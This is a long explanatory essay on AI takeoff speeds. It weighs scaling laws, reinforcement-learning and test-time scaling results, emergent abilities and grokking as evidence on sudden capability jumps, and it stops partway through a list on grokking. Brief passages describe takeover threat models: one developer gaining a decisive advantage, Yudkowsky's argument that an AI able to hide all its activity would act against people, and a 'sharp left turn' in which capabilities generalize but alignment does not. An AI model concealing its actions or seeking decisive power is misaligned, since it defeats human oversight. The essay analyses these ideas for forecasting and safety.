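# Does smooth progress in deep learning count against sudden jumps in AI capability?

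## Sharp jumps, gradual progress and the two camps

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable than people, but they disagree about how abruptly this will happen. Some think AI systems will stay useful but limited for years, until one system gains, within days or months, abilities that outmatch the rest of the world. Others think ability will rise continuously, perhaps very steeply, with each generation doing somewhat more than the last. The dispute is older than today's AI, but those who doubt sudden jumps now base much of their case on the record of deep learning. This method trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and it produced today's chatbots and coding agents. The doubters argue that its record should greatly lower anyone's estimate of how likely a jump is.

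Whether AI improves gradually or in sharp jumps affects how people should prepare. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that a gradual climb would make the danger obvious before it became extreme, so people could test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. Before an abrupt change, the conventional view would still be that powerful AI was thirty years away, and safety methods would have to work the first time, without trial and error. Gradual progress would still be risky, because many companies and states would be competing to drive events, and Alexander sees no single point from which anyone could steer the process. Skeptics in this dispute doubt sharp jumps, but many of them expect AI to become very powerful and dangerous.

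### How developers train these systems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, in which a program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the network's errors on a batch of examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes.

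A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do, and superintelligence means one far better than the best people at nearly all such tasks. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

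### A break in the trend, a high speed and a lead

People often call a takeoff "fast" or "sudden" when they mean one of three things: that progress breaks from its earlier trend, that progress is quick, or that one developer gets far ahead of the others.

A sharp jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden break from the trend equal to years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a hypothetical example in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), its survey of historical technologies. A measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress but took five, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress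 around the development of AGI* gives a much smaller example, a rise in the ratings of chess programs in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress.

Under this definition, whether progress jumped depends partly on the curve used to represent past progress and on the quantity measured. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts counted eleven moderate jumps when it extended past progress along linear or exponential trends, but none when it used a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself rises. Nuclear weapons gave a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar, though on weak evidence. A claim that AI has or has not jumped therefore has to specify a measure and a trend.

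Speed is a separate matter. A fast takeoff lasts from days to a year or two, though writers draw the boundary differently. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

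The best-known test of takeoff speed comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even the "slow" outcome would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

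A takeoff can pass or fail this test without any jump. A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, gives a simple model. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Suppose human output is 100. When AI output also reaches 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the total reached 200, AI output was only about 1 and the total was about 101. Ordinary growth in human output makes the rise over those four years a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

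If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5, because the total then goes from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before, the total had risen by about an eighth, plus ordinary growth. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve throughout. Christiano expected a slower takeoff than this model gives, partly because people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Even with that correction, a continuous takeoff, meaning one in which no advance breaks the trend, can be over in a year.

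How far one developer gets ahead depends on more than the speed of progress or the shape of its curve. In a 2008 debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson listed what lets the best competitor pull away from the rest. Gaps widen when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when past wins help a competitor win again, and they narrow when information leaks and when competitors share standards. AI Impacts thinks that a decisive advantage for one party arguably requires a large jump. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, was a little more cautious, writing that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely to her. Smooth progress can still produce a large lead if it is fast enough. If ability doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead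 has a modest edge, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes its ability eight times as great.

### The debate since 2008

Hanson's opponent in 2008 was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expected an AI to improve itself very quickly once it was able to, an event the two called "foom". Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps its tools to itself and uses them to build better tools until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart's team had come close to testing this idea in the 1960s, when it built the computer mouse and early hypertext as part of such a plan. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how quickly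 a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Christiano took up the gradualist side ten years later. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and AI slightly worse than "incredibly intelligent" would still be enough to transform the world. On this view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact sooner. By Alexander's account, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

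In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then debated directly (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky agreed that there are always precursors but denied that their effects are proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, the almost-critical pile did not produce almost as much power. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the world abruptly ended, partly because regulators would keep weaker AI systems out of most of the economy. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one able to hide everything would act. On self-improvement, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but objected that Christiano had assumed an interval of years without saying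 so, when it might be a month or an hour.

The most quoted image in the case for abruptness comes from Nate Soares, also of MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many domains far outside its training but its alignment does not. He modeled this on the transition from apes to humans and said it does not require an AI that rewrites itself.

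The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope criticized that model in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that humans leapt ahead for a reason specific to evolution, which discarded what each generation had learned until culture began to preserve it. He did not rule out a fast takeoff, and named AI systems that do AI research as one way it could happen. The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest and drew at least one direct reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Steven Byrnes, who himself expects an abrupt takeoff, later reviewed both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and reached a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

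### The skeptics' argument, and what an update requires

Put together, the skeptical case has three premises:

1. As developers have trained networks with more compute and more data, performance has improved along smooth and predictable curves.
2. The improvement has come from scale and many modest refinements, without one decisive insight.
3. The main precedent for a sudden leap in intelligence, human evolution, worked in ways that the training of neural networks does not share.

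Therefore, the skeptics conclude, anyone who once thought a sharp jump likely should now hold a much lower credence in one. (A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability.)

The conclusion is about changing one's mind in response to evidence, and the standard tool for that is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. A credence of 50% is odds of 1:1, and 25% is odds of 1:3. The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

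Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster starts at 1:1 odds on a sharp jump coming and then sees ten years of smooth progress. Suppose those smooth years had a 90% chance if no jump is coming but only a 30% chance if one is, on the assumption that AI lurches forward all the time in a world heading for a jump. The likelihood ratio is 30 to 90, or one third, so the odds of a jump fall to 1:3 and the forecaster's credence in one falls from 50% to 25%.

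But the forecaster might have meant a jump that comes only after AI crosses some threshold, with smooth progress until then. Ten smooth years are as probable on that hypothesis as on the gradual one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 50%. Alexander wrote that Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until sudden death, and that "these worlds look the same until you are dead".

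A forecaster who divides the jump hypothesis equally between the two versions ends up in the middle. Smooth progress then has a 60% chance if a jump is coming, two thirds of its chance if no jump is coming, so the forecaster's credence in a jump falls to 40%. The threshold version now accounts for three quarters of that credence instead of half. Smooth curves can therefore count strongly against one kind of fast-takeoff view and leave another almost unaffected.

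A hypothesis that escapes refutation this way gains no support from the evidence either, so its credibility has to come from the prior odds. Alexander pressed Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs some positive reason to believe in a huge cliff just out of sight, even if there were a few cliffs along the way. AI Impacts reached a similar position in its *Likelihood* article because large jumps are rare in technology generally, though it treated the question as open. Soares accepted an awkward consequence of his own view. He wrote that most of the advance evidence he expected was already in, so people who doubted him in 2022 would probably go on doubting until it was too late.

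The third premise differs from the other two in that, if Pope is right about evolution, the emergence of humans stops being evidence for a jump but does not become evidence against one. Someone who tripled their odds of a jump because of the human example should divide them by three again, and someone who never relied on it should leave theirs unchanged. Christiano made a related point in 2018. Suppose that, before looking at the fossil record, there was a one-in-three chance that evolution would go for ages without selecting for general intelligence and then happen to produce it, for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence being prone to leaps. Then the human leap had at least a one-in-three chance even if intelligence is not prone to leaps, so observing it can at most triple the odds that intelligence is prone to leaps.

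Each side's likelihoods have to be the ones it would have given beforehand. A camp that finds smooth curves surprising can't claim the 90% by explaining afterwards why its theory allowed for them. This is hard to check, because neither side wrote down many forecasts. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their direct exchange looking for a question about the next few years on which they would give different odds. About three months later, they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win was only a little more likely than Christiano did, so even a clear result could not shift the odds between their views by much.

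## Smooth scaling curves and what they predict

The skeptics' first premise, that performance has improved along smooth and predictable curves, rests mainly on scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that estimates a model's prediction error from its size, training data and training compute. The best-known ones, from 2020 and 2022, cover only the pretraining of models far smaller than today's. Researchers have since looked for similar curves in reinforcement learning and in the extra computation a trained model does while answering a question.

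### What the formulas measure

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a 25% chance, and 0 if it gave it a 100% chance. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

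To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models with different amounts of compute and plot each model's loss against its compute on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, so multiplying compute by ten always cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Researchers can extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of up to 1.5 billion weights, using web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three formulas:

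L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants that depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Each formula applies when the quantity in it is the bottleneck, and the compute formula also assumes that developers divide compute optimally between model size and training length.

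Under the third formula, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Kaplan's team measured compute in petaflop-days, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, and estimated C₀ at about 310 million petaflop-days. A model trained with 1,000 petaflop-days should have a loss of 1.88, and one trained with 10,000 a loss of 1.68. The typical probability given to the right token rises from about 15% to about 19%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The trend held while compute varied by a factor of a hundred million, and the team saw no deviation at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

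Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N and D mean the same as before. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can foresee every word a person will write. The constants A (406.4) and B (410.7) set how much loss comes from having too few weights and too little data, respectively. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations.

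The team used this work to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for it. With ten times the compute, and N and D each 3.2 times larger, the predicted loss is 1.86, about 4% lower. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or about 29%. Both teams' formulas describe steady gains from very large increases in compute.

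Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the fixed training schedule and partly to the smaller models in Kaplan's experiments. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute but much less data. According to Hoffmann's 2022 formula, a model with 35 billion weights trained on 0.7 trillion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute. A scaling law therefore describes one way of training, and a better way can shift the whole curve at once. Here the shift reduced the compute needed by roughly a factor of three, which is less than the tenfold step that lowered the loss by 4% in the example.

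### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI later tested such a forecast on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, they used the fitted curve to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of OpenAI's code. The prediction was very accurate.

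The researchers also forecast GPT-4's coding skill, measured by how often its programs solved the Python problems in HumanEval. They registered their predictions before training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts worked well for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

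The method needs smaller models to solve every problem at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a trend from pass rates of zero. It therefore cannot forecast abilities that the smaller models lack entirely, which are the ones that people who believe in sudden jumps have in mind. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected tests on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed the downward trend. OpenAI's report also contains no such forecast for the professional exams, where the change from the previous model was large. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in about the top 10%.

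### From smooth loss to smooth ability

Skeptics of sudden jumps point out that loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, and they argue that a model's abilities depend on how low its loss is. Since a small increase in compute lowers the loss only a little, they conclude that it should add only a little ability, and that a large jump in ability would require a large increase in compute.

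The best-supported claim here is that loss is predictable. The GPT-4 forecast extended the curve ten-thousandfold, and the deviations that Hoffmann's team saw were slight bends at larger scale. But researchers have no agreed explanation for why loss falls as a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason "remains unclear". Without an explanation, it is hard to know what would make the trend stop.

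The link from loss to ability is weaker, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that predicting one token in a thousand requires following a mathematical proof. A new model learns to follow proofs, and the probability it gives to those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on them falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045, about 0.2% of Chinchilla's loss. That change would be too small to notice on a scaling curve, and even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have told a forecaster that the model would learn to follow proofs.

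A skeptic can use the same arithmetic. If the leap affected one token in fifty, the average loss would fall by 0.09, which is more than it would have fallen if Chinchilla had been trained with ten times the compute. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence against a leap that greatly improves prediction across a sizeable share of ordinary writing, but poor evidence about a leap in something that ordinary writing rarely requires, such as original research.

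Average test scores can also hide uneven results. Chinchilla had higher average accuracy than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, yet it did worse on four of them, including college mathematics (32% against 37%). Researchers can fit curves to test scores as well as to loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance on tasks such as arithmetic reasoning as the product of two terms. One levels off as training compute grows, and the other levels off as the model gets more text to work from, so a lack of either limits what the other can add. Fitting such a formula requires scores, so it helps with existing tests that current models can partly do. Whether abilities sometimes appear abruptly while the loss stays smooth is a separate dispute.

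The pretraining formulas support the last part of the inference, that a leap needs a large increase in compute, but developers can make such increases quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute OpenAI used for reasoning training rose about tenfold between its models o1 and o3. Epoch AI wrote that if such jumps came every few months, reasoning training would reach the limit of total training compute in perhaps a year, and growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. A developer can therefore get a quick rise in capability from a smooth curve by moving a large budget to a method that previously received little.

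### Do the laws describe the models or the text?

Skeptics often welcome the finding by Kaplan's team that loss depends strongly on a model's size, data and compute and only weakly on the details of its shape. But this finding also leads to another objection. If the network's design matters so little, the smoothness might come from the text. Human writing contains some very common patterns and many rarer ones, and a model might pick up rarer ones as it grows. A system that learns from something else, such as games against itself or problems whose answers can be checked automatically, might then improve along a different and perhaps steeper curve.

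Within pretraining, the scaling pattern holds on more than one dataset. Kaplan's team tested their models on other collections, including books and Wikipedia, and found that loss improved roughly in step with the loss on the original web pages. Hoffmann's team repeated part of their analysis on a large web collection and on computer code. The best split of compute between model size and data was again even on the web pages and nearly even on code. But people wrote nearly all of this material, so these results can't establish what happens when a model learns from its own attempts.

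The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that growth in pretraining compute stalled and that since late 2024 the trend has been to scale reinforcement learning and the reasoning a model does when it answers. If he is right, the scaling formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe a shrinking share of progress.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the training data, so the data changes as the model improves. Developers also choose the score, which lacks the clear mathematical meaning that loss has. So there was no strong reason to expect the curves to be as orderly as those for loss.

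Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, a GPU being the type of chip that does most AI training. They trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The formula that fitted best was an S-shaped curve:

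R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 91% at ten times M. Progress of this kind is predictable and levels off, but most of it happens within one range of compute.

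Extrapolating the smooth curve worked for a stable recipe once the run was under way. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-weight model, and it correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 hours held up to 45,000. The ceiling, the level at which progress stopped, depended on the recipe. A small technical fix, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher numerical precision, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes became unstable in longer runs, and some that looked better at small budgets did worse at large ones.

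Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested extrapolation on subjects other than the one a model had trained on. They trained one copy of an open model, Qwen3-14B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps and extrapolated to step 350, nearly twice the compute. One was the S-shaped curve, and the other was a line on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points without limit. Both fitted the early data almost equally well. After step 200, the mathematics-only model kept closer to the line, while the other model flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Training on mathematics also moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tests.

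Developers also report smooth gains in their own large runs. Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted its claim that its reinforcement learning now gives "smooth, predictable gains". Cheng and colleagues describe Meta's training scores as rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Meta also claimed that, after nine months of rebuilding its methods, it could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute. If both claims are right, progress was smooth within one training recipe, while compute efficiency improved greatly between recipes.

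For longer extrapolations, the evidence comes from small agents that play video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They measured success by average game score and by Elo, the chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning. To calculate Elo ratings for single-player games, they ran every pair of agents on the same set of game instances and counted the higher score as a win.

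For each tenfold increase in compute, Elo rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The researchers fitted these lines on budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 operations. At 10^18, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points. At 10^19, a hundred times beyond the fit, they were about 11 points too high in both games. The same agents' average scores were less predictable. They extrapolated badly in Starpilot and did not fit a simple line in Craftax.

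The study also found that in Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. The researchers attribute this to the agents first learning to fight enemies, then abandoning fighting to enter a dungeon, which gave more reward. Replacing one skill with another takes less network capacity than accumulating skills, so the smaller model, which saw more of the game for the same compute, had the advantage. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a single scaling law may not hold across all reinforcement-learning environments.

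These results give the skeptics some support, because models can improve smoothly when they learn from their own attempts, not only when they learn from human text. But the support is much narrower than for pretraining. The language-model forecasts extrapolated two to three times beyond the data they were based on, compared with ten thousand times for GPT-4's loss, and the tests they covered resembled the training problems. Anyone who treats the evidence from reinforcement learning as equally strong is relying on an analogy with pretraining.

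### Compute spent on answering

A trained model can use more compute on a single question by making several attempts or reasoning at greater length before it answers. Researchers call this test-time compute. The simplest account treats each additional block of compute as another independent chance of success. If the chance per block is q, the chance of solving the problem within K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^K, which rises smoothly with diminishing returns. For example, a model with a 10% chance per block reaches 65% after ten blocks and 88% after twenty.

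*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains that the account can fail when a model has already found a workable strategy and only needs more room to write out a full proof. Another block of reasoning then helps more than a fresh attempt, so predictions from short reasoning budgets can be wrong for long ones.

A model's success across a whole benchmark also improves in a regular pattern with repeated attempts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier findings that −log P falls roughly as a power of k, where P is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Looped models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, also improve along a predictable curve as loops are added. But *Parcae* (2026) found that the gains stopped near the number of loops the models had used in training.

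Longer reasoning does not always help, and some smooth curves come from how researchers control its length. One common method cuts the model off at a set point, or makes it continue by adding the word "Wait" when it tries to finish. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the resulting upward curve to the cutting, which made the models do worse than they normally would. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that as reasoning grew longer, accuracy held up on standard arithmetic tests but fell on some tasks designed to find failures.

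Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Ord thinks the recent gains from reinforcement learning were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that further increases in compute of this size will soon be impractical. If he is right, a sudden leap from reinforcement learning is less likely.

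Epoch AI replied that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argued that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. If that is common, a measured exchange rate between reinforcement learning and test-time compute misses part of the effect of reinforcement learning.

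In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model was tested on a planning puzzle called BoxNet. Before training on mathematics, it solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 9.9% and 51%. Their mathematical model shows that training can produce such a gain by making rare strategies more common, even if it adds no new ones. A task that seems to have become possible all at once may therefore have had a small chance of success all along. On mathematics tests, however, the trained models often did better in a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024.

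## Abilities that appear suddenly on smooth curves

Individual abilities can appear suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth, and researchers have collected many cases that look like this, which they call emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score stays near what random guessing would earn, then climbs well above it past a certain scale. Extending the flat part of the graph would not predict the climb. These cases are the strongest evidence from deep learning for a fast takeoff.

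### Where scores left chance level

Wei's team surveyed published results, many of them from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples and then a new problem, without further training. Several came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Its arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on it stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion. Other abilities appeared at quite different sizes, as a selection from the team's list shows.

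| Ability | Models | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from written-out steps on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

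Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed without the changes they had proposed, just by growing from 62 billion weights to 540 billion, so even GPT-3's own developers had misread the flat curve.

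The thresholds also vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. Wei's team thought better training data might explain the difference. A threshold therefore applies to one way of training, as a scaling law does.

The graphs also have few points. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a large jump in arithmetic between its two largest models, but the larger had 13 times as many weights as the smaller. Without models of sizes in between, we can't tell whether the ability rose steeply or appeared abruptly.

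### The scoring rule

In 2023, three Stanford researchers offered a simpler explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then:

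accuracy ≈ p^L

A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer fully correct 0.1% of the time. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Per-token accuracy may have grown steadily, but the test score stays near zero until that accuracy is high. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which the team acknowledged is false, but the resulting curves looked much like the published ones.

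A short test can hide the early growth. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gets 2.8% of ten-token answers right, so on a test of 20 questions it will score zero more often than not. On a test of 1,000 questions it would get about 28 right.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the models appeared to gain the ability suddenly when answers were four or five digits long. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this score, performance improved smoothly with model size. When the team kept the all-or-nothing rule but generated many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

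They also checked the abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey, had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. That share would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those rules anyway, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. The team then rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

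Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports a jump that the researchers created on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly in the same networks.

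But all-or-nothing scoring can't make a climb steep by itself. Since loss is minus the logarithm of p, accuracy equals e^(−L × loss per token). For accuracy to go from 10% to 90%, the loss on the answer has to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever the answer's length. In Kaplan's formula, ten times the compute lowers the average loss on ordinary text by only about 11%. So if a score climbs from almost nothing to almost perfect over a tenfold increase in compute, the loss on that kind of problem must have fallen far faster than the average loss. The scoring rule explains why early progress didn't show in the score, but not why progress on that task was so rapid.

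Jason Wei answered the Stanford team in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In 2022, his own team had found that loss, a smoother score, improved on six emergent tasks while accuracy stayed near chance, but this had not helped them predict where accuracy would rise. He also noted that loss itself has a large kink on one task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for pronunciation.

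Other researchers made similar objections in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic said that discontinuities remain even with continuous scores and single-step answers. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict when a score will improve abruptly. Schaeffer's team had written that it was not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages.

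### What happens inside the network

Small networks allow a more direct test because researchers can examine their weights as an ability forms. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

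The team then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and reads the sum from the resulting angle. It does this at five speeds of rotation, which the researchers call key frequencies, and the correct answer is the one that fits all five resulting angles.

Knowing this let them look for the method earlier in training. For one measure, they deleted everything except the five key frequencies and checked how well the network did with what remained. For another, they deleted only the key frequencies, to see how far the network could manage without them. Both measures changed steadily before the jump, and the team divided training into three phases:

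1. The network memorizes the training pairs.
2. The general method forms alongside the memorized answers, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low.
3. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorized answers.

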